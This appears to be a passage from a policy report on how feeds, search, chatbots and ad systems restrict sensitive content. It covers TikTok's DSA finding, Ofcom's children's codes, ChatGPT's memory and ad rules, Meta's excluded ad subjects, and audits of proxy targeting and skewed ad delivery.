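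To apply the limit, the platform must label videos it considers acceptable, count how many of each kind it has shown each person, and let the count override the ranking. But if it labels breakups, grief, loneliness and insomnia separately and allows 10 of each, Ben's feed could still contain 40 gloomy videos out of 50. A limit of 10 in 50 also allows 200 in 1,000, which someone who watches a lot could get through in a week. The ranking model also works against the limit, because each sad video Ben finishes makes it predict that he will watch the next.

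The count is also sensitive. The platform already has Ben's viewing history, but a running total of his sad videos turns that history into an explicit sign that he may be depressed. A use limit would have to keep the total away from the ad system.

European regulators have begun to treat repetition as a fault in the recommender. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the finding concerns sequences of similar videos. It rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. The Commission said TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit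 holes’*). TikTok can still contest the finding. If it stands, TikTok would have to do more than remove videos. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the proposed fixes would change how the algorithm prioritises recommendations.

It is hard to tell from documents whether a repetition limit works. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises the audits under the same act for borrowing their methods from financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow. An auditor might confirm that TikTok has a repetition limit and see it work once, while a user with a different history gets the same theme for hours. TikTok's explanations may not help the auditor much. The paper cites research on accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words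 "You commented on similar videos".

### When someone searches

Middle-tier videos, which TikTok will not recommend, can still appear in search, and the person searching for them may be in more danger than the average viewer. Platforms therefore intervene in search as well. TikTok blocks or redirects searches that break its rules, along with hashtags that have become overwhelmingly associated with forbidden videos. Meta announced in January 2024 that it would hide Instagram's search results for terms related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and direct people to expert help.

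Such a system compares the search with a list of terms and, if it finds a match, replaces some or all of the results with a helpline or a page of advice. It doesn't need a profile, because the person has just typed what they are looking for. But a misspelling or slang term that the company hasn't listed can get past it. It may also block someone looking for other people in recovery, unless the replacement page leads to them.

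Search suggestions need a separate rule because completing a half-typed phrase is a form of recommendation. TikTok says it does not suggest terms associated with graphic and disturbing themes, and lets users report suggestions that break its guidelines.

### Teenagers and Ofcom's codes

Platforms often hide from teenagers the kinds of content that they merely avoid recommending to adults. Instagram tries to keep certain posts about self-harm and eating disorders from under-16s, even if they follow the account that shared them. Rodgers (2024), a psychologist writing on Meta's website for parents, said the change would stop teenagers from finding or seeing such material. Instagram still allows posts about support and recovery for all ages. TikTok also protects young creators by not recommending videos made by anyone under 16 and by limiting direct messages to users aged 16 and over.

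These defaults are a form of personalization. *Personalization and Youth Online* (2026), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum by Hales and Hawkins, classifies the use of age to apply stricter filters as "demographic personalization". Hales and Hawkins distinguish such functional uses of data from uses meant to increase engagement or revenue, which they consider riskier. A law that banned all personalization for minors could therefore remove some of their protection.

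In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 obliges platforms to protect children, and the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice with measures they can take to comply. A platform may meet its duties in another way, so the codes are closer to an approved method than to a direct command. The children's codes have applied since July 2025. Three of their measures concern recommender systems on platforms that carry enough risk:

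- Keep out of children's feeds any post that available signals suggest may be pornography, or may encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
- Leave out, or push well down, posts that may belong to a wider group, including violence, bullying, and content that promotes depression or shames people's bodies.
- On large platforms, let children say that they don't want a recommended post, and adjust the feed accordingly.

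The word "may" means the platform should act on suspicion, before a moderator has reached a decision, so some harmless posts will disappear from children's feeds. That is a smaller loss than removal, because the posts stay on the platform. Neither group includes gambling. The measures also sort posts by kind and set no limit on how many similar posts a child may see, although ranking depressing posts lower should make long runs of them less common.

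On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament changes to four of Ofcom's codes and a new code on technology for detecting illegal material. The minister for online safety said in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) that the changes would recommend removing illegal content from children's recommender feeds. The drafts are in *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). Parliament has 40 days to reject them, so they were not yet in force in early December. They would do little about a run of sad videos, because each video is legal.

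### An assistant that writes its own answers

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children have taken up chatbots faster than adults, and that both use them for companionship. Ofcom's recommender measures assume a system that picks from existing posts, which can be labelled in advance. A chatbot writes each answer on request, usually for one reader, so the company must train the model to follow the rule or check each answer as the model produces it. There is also no creator to notice that something has been withheld, and no popular video to send for a second review.

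The closest equivalent to the middle tier is an assistant that answers questions about a restricted subject but does not bring it up. If the man who is trying to stop betting asks how odds work, the assistant explains them, but it does not suggest the races when he asks what to do on Saturday.

Deciding what counts as asking is harder in a conversation than on a feed. On a feed, following an account or typing a search is a distinct act that the platform can record. In a conversation, the man might write that he is bored and has £50 to spend, which isn't a request for a bet but could be related to one. A company would have to decide in advance how the assistant treats such remarks, and for a restricted subject the safer choice is not to count them as asking.

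A rule against raising the subject of gambling could keep the assistant from steering a user with a gambling problem away from a casino, as could a ban on using his history. The rule should therefore stop the assistant from promoting gambling unasked, but leave it some room to mention his problem when it is relevant to his request. A feed seldom needs this exception, because leaving out one video rarely makes the rest of the feed worse.

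The repetition limit is harder to apply to chatbots. An assistant might give a user sound advice about cutting calories in one chat, a lighter recipe in the next, and an exercise plan in a third. Each answer could pass a check, but two months of them could amount to coaching someone through an eating disorder. As with Ben's videos, checking answers one at a time can't detect this, so the company has to count themes across chats. That requires some record of past conversations, which conflicts with a user's decision to turn memory off unless the company keeps a separate count used only for safety.

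Counting how often a subject comes up also means something different when the user chooses it. Ben's feed selected his sad videos, so showing him fewer is an obvious remedy. A lonely person who writes to an assistant about loneliness every night chooses the subject each time, and refusing the thirty-first conversation could do real harm. A more useful count would separate the chats where the user raised the subject from those where the assistant did. If the user raised weight in three chats and the assistant raised it in seven, the company is responsible for the seven, and a limit could apply to those. The user's three may call for a different response, such as suggesting a doctor.

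The rule to show crisis resources is the easiest to transfer, since it depends on what the person has just typed. An assistant can also recognise distress in messages that contain none of the listed words. A search engine can replace its results with those resources, but someone talking to an assistant will probably write back. Repeating a helpline number under every reply may feel dismissive, so the assistant has to give the number and keep answering carefully.

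The rule for teenagers needs more adaptation. Instagram hides some posts about self-harm from under-16s who have chosen to follow the account that posted them. An assistant that copied this rule literally would refuse a 15-year-old who asks about self-harm, perhaps because she is worried about a friend. The exception for support and recovery would have to become the main rule, so that the assistant still talks to her but withholds methods and encouragement.

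## The written rules of chatbots with memory and ads

ChatGPT stores information about its users and shows some of them ads beside its answers. OpenAI has separate rules for each, and it is fairly permissive about what ChatGPT may store but fairly strict about which conversations may show ads. Past chats and memories can also help choose which ads a user sees, and OpenAI has published much less about that.

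### What ChatGPT may keep

OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless users explicitly asked it to. This was weaker than a ban, because ChatGPT could still save a diagnosis.

OpenAI's promise about health details also fits ChatGPT's 2024 memory better than its current one. In 2024 ChatGPT kept a list of separate notes, and OpenAI could influence whether it added "has diabetes" to the list. In April 2025 ChatGPT began drawing on all of a paying user's past conversations, and free users got a lighter version in June. A chat about insulin is already in that history, so ChatGPT can use it later without making a note. OpenAI announced both changes at the top of the 2024 post but left the promise unchanged.

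On its current help page, OpenAI omits the 2024 default and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. It advises users who want to avoid this to choose a non-personalized temporary chat. Anthropic's Claude saves sensitive topics only if users turn on a setting, so someone who never opens the settings page is better protected on Claude.

Parents can also manage memory on a linked teenager's ChatGPT account, and employers can manage it in a company workspace. OpenAI is more careful with hospitals than with individuals. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer kind of memory, which draws on past chats, is off by default. An administrator can allow it, but OpenAI says its contract for handling patient data under American health privacy law does not cover the feature, and it tells staff not to enter patient data when using the feature. A patient who types the same details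 into a personal account gets only the general warning.

### What deletion does

Suppose the man who lost his savings betting wants ChatGPT to forget it. He has several controls, and most of them leave something behind.

| What he does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the losses less often | The chat, file or email that the fact came from |
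| Deletes the chat | The chat goes | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that note | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | OpenAI deletes what the memory summary shows and turns memory off | Past chats |

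To remove the fact completely, he has to delete both the note and the chat where he first mentioned his losses. He then has to look for it in the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If he only turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories, including of his losses, from the chats still in his history.

OpenAI promises only that "Don't mention this again" will make ChatGPT refer to a fact less often, which is weaker than a limit on use. The fact stays in the system, and an assistant could comply fully while still letting the losses affect which hotels it recommends. The user could check the "Sources" that sometimes appear below an answer, but OpenAI warns that these may not show everything that shaped it.

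### Connected health accounts

Some users can link ChatGPT to their medical providers, Apple Health or Android Health Connect, which lets it read test results, prescriptions and heart-rate records. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, the company does not use data synced from connected accounts to target ads or train its foundation models.

The limit depends on where the data came from, and it becomes less certain once the user discusses the records. If memory is on, conversations that use connected accounts can create memories. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may also use those conversations, and content derived from the records, to improve its models. The notice's section on ads covers the synced data but does not mention conversations or memories.

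Say a woman connects her clinic's records to ChatGPT and asks what a high blood-sugar result means. ChatGPT explains the result and saves a memory that she is managing diabetes. OpenAI has promised not to use the test result to target ads, but the promise covers the memory only if a memory still counts as "data synced". OpenAI treats records and conversations differently for training, so it may well do the same for ads. It could remove the doubt by adding "or anything derived from it" to the sentence about ads.

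The notice also shows how far OpenAI has moved from the 2024 default. Asking about a test result with memory on is enough for ChatGPT to remember the woman's diabetes, even though she never asked it to.

### Where ads may appear

ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its answers on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI is testing a newer format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, last updated on 20 November 2026, bars ads from two kinds of conversation.

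"Brand-unsafe contexts" are conversations that a company would not want its name beside, such as those involving terrorism, weapons, profanity, political campaigning, suicide crises or discussions about gambling. "Sensitive user contexts" concern the user's state, including unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a sensitive health condition in the user or someone close to them, and vulnerability caused by grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship.

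The man's confession falls into both groups because it concerns gambling and a financial crisis. Other conversations fall into only one. Someone who asks how to bet at blackjack may be happy, but the subject alone can keep ads away. A supermarket would have no reason to avoid advertising beside a widow's request for recipes for one, but the policy may protect her if she mentions her husband's death.

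It may also fail to protect her. OpenAI considers whether a subject is central to the conversation and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference does not necessarily block ads, and presenting a subject as fiction or education does not automatically permit them. The system has to classify the widow's remark, made in a question about soup, as either a sensitive disclosure or a passing reference.

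Google's rule for sensitive products limits the audiences an advertiser can use, based on what the ad is for. OpenAI's placement rule applies based on the conversation and needs no profile of the user, so it can protect someone who has just created an account, as long as the trouble is visible in what they write.

### Who may advertise

OpenAI bans all gambling ads, including those for sports betting, lotteries and poker with cash prizes. The ban protects the man better than Google's certification system does, because a licensed bookmaker can advertise on Google but not on ChatGPT. It also works without OpenAI having to know that he has a gambling problem.

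The ban has two exceptions that matter to someone like him. OpenAI may allow a casino to advertise rooms, travel or shows if gambling is not the focus, and may allow ads for digital games without real-money betting or cash prizes. So ChatGPT might show an ad for the casino hotel that a careful assistant would avoid recommending. The games exception could also allow ads for slot-machine apps that pay out nothing, much as Google's exception for social casino apps does.

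Health and financial companies need OpenAI's approval to advertise. In the United States, OpenAI may approve ads for products including supplements, health insurance, medical tests, credit cards and personal loans. It bars ads for debt settlement and credit repair, and for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". Outside the United States, it generally prohibits health ads and allows financial ads only with its approval.

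Before an ad runs, OpenAI reviews the advertiser, then the ad and the page it links to, and finally the conversation where it would appear. Software, including language models, does most of this work and passes some cases to people. OpenAI rejects any ad or page that its systems cannot evaluate. Users can report an ad they consider unsafe or misleading, but OpenAI decides whether the ad broke the rules.

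### The changelog, March to November 2026

OpenAI has revised the policy seven times since publishing it.

| Version | Month | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March | First publication |
| 1.1 | April | Stopped blocking ads by default beside medical, legal and financial advice |
| 1.2 | May | Explained how OpenAI reviews ads and enforces its standards |
| 1.3 | July | Added rules for advertisers and clarified which health and financial products qualify, and where |
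| 1.4 | August | Clarified its position on housing and job listings |
| 1.5 | August | Stated that ads for legal services are permitted in the United States |
| 1.6 | September | Clarified its right to decline ads that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position |
| 1.7 | November | Added detail to the existing placement and advertiser policies |

The April change matters most for restricted categories. OpenAI said in its launch announcement of 9 February, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". That presumably ruled out ads next to a question about which painkiller suits a stiff back. Since April, ads can appear there unless OpenAI decides the conversation is sensitive.

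OpenAI called this "a more precise approach", and the description has some merit. Someone choosing reading glasses is in a sense asking about health, but an optician's ad would hardly exploit them. The old rule was easier to check, though, because an outsider only had to find an ad beside medical advice. Now the outsider must also show that the health condition was "sensitive", a word the policy does not define. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* likewise cautions that a count of ads beside commercial health queries does not by itself prove a breach.

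Search Engine Journal pointed out that OpenAI had updated its launch announcement three times, most recently in August, without correcting the sentence about regulated topics. OpenAI did change its user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. In mid-August, PPC Land (2026) quoted the page as excluding "sensitive or regulated topics", but it now excludes only "sensitive topics", including personal health, mental health and politics.

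The changelog describes each version in a sentence or two and does not reproduce the old wording, so a reader of the November entry cannot tell whether the added detail changed which conversations count as sensitive.

### From a memory to an ad

Placement rules concern the current conversation, but the choice of ad can draw on much more. If a user has ad personalization on, OpenAI may use their past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads. It combines these with the current conversation, the text of the ad and the advertiser's targeting selections. A separate page for advertisers, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, says they can supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their product might be relevant. Eligible ads then compete in an auction based on both relevance and the advertisers' bids.

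Suppose a woman in Ohio on the Free plan told ChatGPT in October that she had run up debts on betting apps. That chat carried no ads. In November she asks for a cheap weekend in Chicago, and two approved advertisers compete to appear below the answer. OpenAI gives no formula, but a simple version of such an auction would be

Score = bid × relevance

A luggage shop bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.3, so its score is 0.9. A personal loan company bids $5, but a loan has little to do with a weekend away, so its relevance is 0.1 and its score is 0.5. The luggage shop wins. If the system also takes her debts into account and raises the loan's relevance to 0.25, the lender scores 1.25 and wins instead.

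This outcome would break none of OpenAI's published ad rules described so far. Approved advertisers in the United States may advertise personal loans, the conversation about Chicago is harmless, and the lender never sees the memory. A casino resort advertising its rooms could benefit in the same way.

OpenAI may well filter out memories like hers, since it says it uses only "select signals" from a user's wider history. But it describes no such filter in its ad policy, its two help pages on ads, its memory page or its launch announcement. The health notice excludes only synced records. The user help page includes a question about which signals OpenAI does not use to show ads, and the answer ends with a list of things advertisers never receive, including sensitive information about health and politics. OpenAI is promising there not to share this information with advertisers, but it doesn't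 say how its own system may use it.

The launch announcement comes closest to setting a limit on selection. In it, OpenAI said it would develop "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" as the programme grew. Such guardrails might stop an advertiser from reaching twelve people with a rare disease, but they would not necessarily stop a lender from reaching a million people with debts.

A stricter rule could exist in OpenAI's general privacy policy or in its internal policies. PPC Land reports that the US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 covers purchase data from advertisers and the sharing of user information with marketing partners. The report mentions no bar on sensitive memories, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a news summary could easily leave one out.

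Memory can also influence ad selection through the assistant's answers. With personalized ads on, OpenAI counts "personalized model responses" among the signals for choosing ads. If ChatGPT told the woman to avoid hotels with casinos because of her debts, the conversation would contain a sensitive disclosure, and the placement rule might block the ad. The assistant would weaken this protection by tactfully leaving out her debts, because the conversation would then contain no disclosure to trigger the rule.

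The promise that advertisers see only totals has a limit too. A lender could write a context hint about people struggling with debt and put a tracking code unique to that ad in its web address, which OpenAI permits. Anyone who clicked would arrive at the lender's site with the code attached. The lender could then reasonably guess that the visitor had debts, even though OpenAI had not directly disclosed anything. It could not be sure, because hints only guide the matching.

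Advertisers may also use their own lists to target ads on ChatGPT, where PPC Land reports that custom audience targeting appeared in May 2026. Google bars advertisers from using such audiences for ads for sensitive products, but OpenAI's ad policy has no corresponding rule. An approved health advertiser could therefore face a tighter limit on Google than on ChatGPT.

The woman can protect herself by turning off ad personalization, or only the "Past chats and memory" setting. She can look up the topics OpenAI uses to make her ads more relevant, which might show whether debt is one of them. If she deletes her ads data, OpenAI clears those topics and her ad history but not her chats, so the October conversation could presumably influence her ads again while the setting is on. She can also avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages.

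These controls are broad. OpenAI describes no way for a user to keep one subject, such as debt, out of ad selection while allowing the rest, although some advertisers can list "Negative Phrases" to keep their ads away from particular subjects.

Under a narrower rule, OpenAI could mark any memory made from a conversation it judged too sensitive for ads, and not use that memory to choose later ads. The assistant could still use the memory to steer the woman away from a casino hotel. The marks would repeat every mistake the ad placement system made, and OpenAI would have to go back through chats it had never checked for ad suitability. But the rule would stop the company from using a confession to target ads after it had judged the original conversation too sensitive for them.

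OpenAI does not yet offer personalized ads in most of Europe. In August 2026 it told users there that ads would at first depend on the current topic, general location and device type, and would not use past chats or memories. According to PPC Land, OpenAI promised to ask each user to opt in before personalizing ads. Its help page still lists personalized ads as unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but makes no such exception for Britain.

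### Meta's excluded subjects

Meta's rule applies to the information it uses to choose ads. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to personalize posts and ads on its apps. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots.

Meta says it does not use seven subjects to select ads: health, religion, politics, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation, union membership and philosophical beliefs. The list is close to the one in Article 9 of the GDPR, and both leave out gambling, debt and grief. A conversation about a losing streak might therefore mark the user as interested in betting.

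The two companies' rules therefore protect different subjects at different points.

| Subject of a chat | May ChatGPT show an ad beside it? | Has Meta excluded it from choosing later ads? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | No | Yes, as health |
| Gambling losses | No | Not by name |
| Grief after a death | No | Not by name |
| Trade union membership | Policy does not name it | Yes |

Unlike OpenAI's published rules, Meta's exclusion restricts how information from a chat can be used for later ads. Meta's announcement covers both ads and recommended posts, but it excludes the seven subjects only from ads. Someone who asks Meta's assistant about an eating disorder might not see ads based on that chat but still see related videos in their feed. For those videos, Instagram's limits on recommending posts about eating disorders would matter more than the chat rule.

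Conversations that mix ordinary and sensitive topics are another difficulty. If a user writes, "I've started hiking since my heart attack," Meta would have to use the hiking and discard the heart attack, and it does not explain how it separates the two. Even if it separated them cleanly, the remaining topics could serve as a proxy for the illness. Someone who asks about gentle walks, low-salt recipes and blood-pressure monitors reveals a good deal about their health without naming an illness.

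Meta AI users have less control than ChatGPT users. They can adjust their ad preferences, but TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that they cannot opt out. Chats on WhatsApp affect the other apps only if the user has linked the accounts. The newsletter The Deep View reported that the change would not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea because of their privacy laws. Meta does not say in its announcement what its assistant remembers between conversations or how a user can make it forget a subject.

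### Whether the DSA's ad rules reach chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* records. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, and the threshold for this designation is 45 million. Only Google Search and Bing were already in that category, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

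The designation does not settle whether the act's ban on ads based on profiling with sensitive data applies. That ban, in Article 26(3), binds "providers of online platforms", and the act defines search engines separately. PPC Land lists Article 26 among the rules that matter after designation, but the ban mentions only platforms. So does Article 28(2), which bans profiling minors for ads. *What does the DSA mean for online advertising and adtech?*, by Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, quotes both provisions.

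Part of ChatGPT may still be a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that a custom GPT meets the act's definition because a paying user can configure a version of ChatGPT and publish it for any registered user to find. They say a private prompt doesn't meet the definition, because the public cannot see it. On this view, the ban might cover an ad in a public custom GPT but not the same ad in an ordinary chat, even if the user revealed the same information in both.

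OpenAI's ad system might also count as a platform. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that ad networks, which place ads on other companies' websites, are platforms because they store ads for advertisers and spread them to the public. OpenAI's system does much the same inside ChatGPT. The argument is untested for ChatGPT, and Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius call it their most controversial conclusion even for ad networks. The Commission has not designated any ad network.

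If Article 26(3) did apply, OpenAI could still dispute whether its ads involve profiling. Profiling involves evaluating something about a person, and Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that a company may not be doing so when it targets ads using a fact the person has declared, such as being gay. This exception would matter far more for chatbots than for feeds, because people tell chatbots so much about themselves. It fits a single saved note reasonably well, but is much harder to apply to a profile that ChatGPT has composed from months of conversations. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that using memory to shape answers should count as profiling.

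Whether Article 26(3) covers ChatGPT will matter most if OpenAI introduces personalized ads in Europe. Explicit consent can satisfy the GDPR but not Article 26(3). Draft guidelines from the EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, describe the article as complementing the GDPR's prohibitions. If the article covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's planned opt-in could not authorise ads based on profiling with health memories, though a valid opt-in might if it doesn't. The man would get little help either way, because Article 9 doesn't cover gambling unless his remarks reveal a disorder.

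The ban on profiling minors for ads matters less for OpenAI, whose own rule is to show no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It identifies them from users' stated age and from predictions based on their behaviour, including the subjects they discuss. The rule goes further than Article 28(2), which bans only ads based on profiling, but it works only if OpenAI identifies the minor.

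Other duties clearly cover search engines and will apply to ChatGPT by January 2027. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires very large search engines to assess risks to public health, minors and mental well-being, including how their ad selection systems affect those risks. They must then take reasonable measures, which may include changing the ad system. These duties are vaguer than a ban, but they are not limited to Article 9 data, so gambling and debt can count.

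It is less certain how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many chats never search the web. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and they say that OpenAI must account for its advertising.

OpenAI must also publish a searchable repository of its ads, including the main parameters used to target particular groups. Olaizola Rosenblat wants context hints included, since they would show whether a company had asked to advertise to people describing symptoms. OpenAI could object that hints describe conversations, not groups of people, and she asks the Commission to settle the point in guidelines. Even with the hints, the repository would record what the advertiser requested and might not show how OpenAI delivered the ad,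 for example if its system used a memory of debt to decide who saw a loan ad.

Vetted researchers may be able to learn more, because the act lets them request internal data to study systemic risks. OpenAI must also assess these risks before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on them. Memory-based ads in Europe would probably count as such a feature, and the Commission could ask for the assessment's supporting documents.

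## Outside tests of ad targeting and ad delivery

Researchers and journalists mostly test an advertising platform's rules with tools available to any advertiser: the targeting menu, an estimate of how many people an ad could reach, and a report on who saw it. Nearly all the tests described here concern Meta. Most measured race, gender or politics, because American voter records let outsiders build audiences whose make-up they already know. No public register lists people with diabetes or gambling debts, so researchers have much better evidence on how these rules fail than on how often they fail for health or gambling.

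### What Meta's deletions left behind

The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind*, published in May 2022, examined the targeting menu after Meta's removals that January. The journalists had started listing sensitive terms in October 2021, using data from a national panel of Facebook users, and added terms that Facebook's tools recommended. An advertiser who typed "African American culture", for example, got the suggestion "BET", a television channel aimed at Black viewers. At the end of January, the journalists searched for the terms again to see which had been removed.

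They compared terms using Facebook's estimates of audience size. One way to express the result is

Overlap = people with both interests ÷ people with the surviving interest

After "Fox News Channel" was removed from the menu of interests, Jeanine Pirro, a Fox News presenter, remained. The Markup found that 86% of people with the Pirro interest also had the "Fox News Channel" interest. "BET" was removed too, but "BET Hip Hop Awards" remained, and the two audiences overlapped by 99%.

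Advertisers may not be able to reach everyone they could before, even when the surviving audience overlaps heavily with the deleted one. If the surviving audience is small, nearly all its members may belong to the deleted audience while most of the deleted audience stays out of reach. The Markup reported that some pairs reached almost exactly the same users. For "gay pride", it gave a count instead, reporting that advertisers could still reach more than 13 million of the same people through "RuPaul's Drag Race".

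The evidence on health was weaker. Facebook had removed "Autism Awareness" but left "Epidemiology of autism", and removed "Diabetes mellitus awareness" but left "Sugar substitute". The Markup gave no overlap figures for these pairs, but it found that Medtronic, which makes medical devices, had used "Sugar substitute" to advertise an insulin pen. Medtronic evidently considered the interest useful for reaching people with diabetes, though many people buy sweeteners for other reasons.

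Facebook removed several of the terms after The Markup asked about them, and Medtronic said it had stopped using "Sugar substitute". A recruiter for medical studies of gay and bisexual men told The Markup that his group had switched from "LGBT culture" to "RuPaul's Drag Race", and that recruitment was steady. Meta has since merged many interests, so the 2022 pairs come from an outdated list of targeting options.

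### Measuring a proxy without inside data

The Markup had to think of a likely substitute, or let Facebook suggest one, before measuring it. Sapiezynski and colleagues instead measured every targeting criterion that political advertisers used on Facebook in the month before the November 2022 US midterm elections. They collected the criteria from Facebook's public archive of political ads, which covered 22,479 advertiser accounts, and found just over 19,000: 14,662 interests, 4,236 demographic criteria and 269 behaviours.

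Their main method began with voter records from seven southern states where voters report their race. The researchers drew samples of two million people, each all Democrats, all Republicans, all white, all Black or all Hispanic, and uploaded them to Facebook as customer lists. Facebook's tool then estimated how many people on each list were active users and how many of those had a given interest. The researchers never had to run or pay for an ad. They compared two groups with the formula

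Skew = (share of group A − share of group B) ÷ (share of group A + share of group B)

The result runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning the interest is equally common in both groups. Facebook estimated that 12.3% of the active Republicans and 5.2% of the active Democrats were interested in the musician Ted Nugent, which gives a skew of 0.40 towards Republicans. The media company The Shade Room had a skew of 0.88 towards Black users, which means Facebook had assigned the interest to Black users in the sample about 16 times as often as to white users.

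The second method needs no voter records, so it could work in countries that do not publish them. The researchers looked up the Facebook pages most popular with people who shared an interest, followed those pages to their outside websites, and averaged existing scores of how often Democrats and Republicans linked to each site. The two methods' results had a moderate correlation of 0.51, which rose to 0.66 when the researchers dropped the four most common websites, which were popular with almost everyone and so were weak evidence of political leaning.

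Neither method depends on an interest's name, which can be misleading. For example, the interest "The Breakfast Club (movie)" was a strong proxy for being Black. The researchers suspect that Facebook had confused the 1985 film with a radio show of the same name. Facebook was probably wrong about what these people liked, but an advertiser who chose the film would still have reached a mostly Black audience. A rule that bans only accurate inferences would not cover this case.

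Advertisers spent about $3 million on ads that excluded people interested in Ted Nugent, and $1.2 million on ads aimed at people interested in The Shade Room. Among accounts that a transparency group had classed as Republican-leaning, 46.7% of the interests used skewed Republican and 9.6% skewed Democratic. Democratic-leaning accounts favoured interests that skewed Democratic, but by a smaller margin.

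The spending does not prove that each advertiser meant to evade Meta's rules. Facebook published targeting choices as weekly totals for each account, so the researchers often could not match an interest to a particular ad. An advertiser might also choose "deer hunting" because the ad is about hunting. Skew explained only about a fifth of the variation in how the two parties divided their spending, and no interest covered everyone in one group and no one in the other, as a perfect proxy would.

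Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that deleting obvious targeting options can make matters worse. A user who sees "political affiliation" among their ad preferences can turn it off, but cannot be expected to guess that a reality show is being used as a proxy for it. Deletion also favors campaigns with data teams, which can find such proxies, over small campaigns that cannot. The researchers suggest replacing the long menu of options with a short list of safe criteria in high-stakes areas.

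Meta now does something like this for housing, jobs and financial products. As of May 2026, under its *Special Ad Categories*, Meta limits these advertisers in the United States, Canada and Europe to interests from an approved list and bars lookalike audiences. Those in the United States also cannot target an area with a radius of less than 15 miles, which makes it harder to use a neighbourhood as a proxy for race. The categories do not include health or gambling.

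### Delivery after the menu is clean

Even a perfect list of targeting options would not determine who sees an ad, because an advertiser's budget rarely covers everyone it targets. Removing an option therefore leaves more of the selection to Meta's software. Meta has continued to shift decisions from advertisers to automated systems. In August, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* that brands would also lose the power to choose which of Meta's apps show their ads, and that an automated system would choose instead.

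Ali and colleagues (2019) isolated the delivery stage by running paired ads at the same time, with the same budget and targeted audience. Besides the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, they ran ads for real kinds of jobs. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female.

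Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers estimated race from location. They built an audience of Black voters from one set of areas and white voters from another. Facebook's report on where the ad appeared then showed roughly how many viewers belonged to each group. The researchers repeated the test with the areas swapped, which ruled out heavier Facebook use in one region as the explanation.

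The software might have sorted people by qualifications, since lumber and cashier jobs call for different experience. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this possibility in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing jobs with similar requirements, such as delivery driving for a pizza chain and for a grocery service. The two companies' existing drivers differed in gender makeup. On Facebook, the ads' audiences differed in the same direction. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so ad auctions do not inevitably skew delivery.

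These experiments are now five to seven years old, and none tested illness or gambling. Ads for betting or insulin would probably show the same effect, because regular gamblers and people with diabetes leave plenty of clicks to learn from, but the experiments cannot show how large it would be.

### Removing the attribute from the model

Another remedy is to keep the sensitive attribute out of the software. Facebook tried this after its 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. For housing, job and credit ads, it replaced Lookalike Audiences with Special Ad Audiences, which also found people similar to an advertiser's customers but without using age, gender or certain other attributes.

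For a time Facebook offered both versions of the tool, so researchers could compare them directly. In *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”* (2022), Sapiezynski and other researchers gave both versions the same source lists, whose make-up they controlled, and measured the resulting audiences. Even the version that could not use gender produced a mostly male audience from a mostly male source list. Imana and colleagues cite the test as evidence that a settlement's promises do not guarantee fair delivery.

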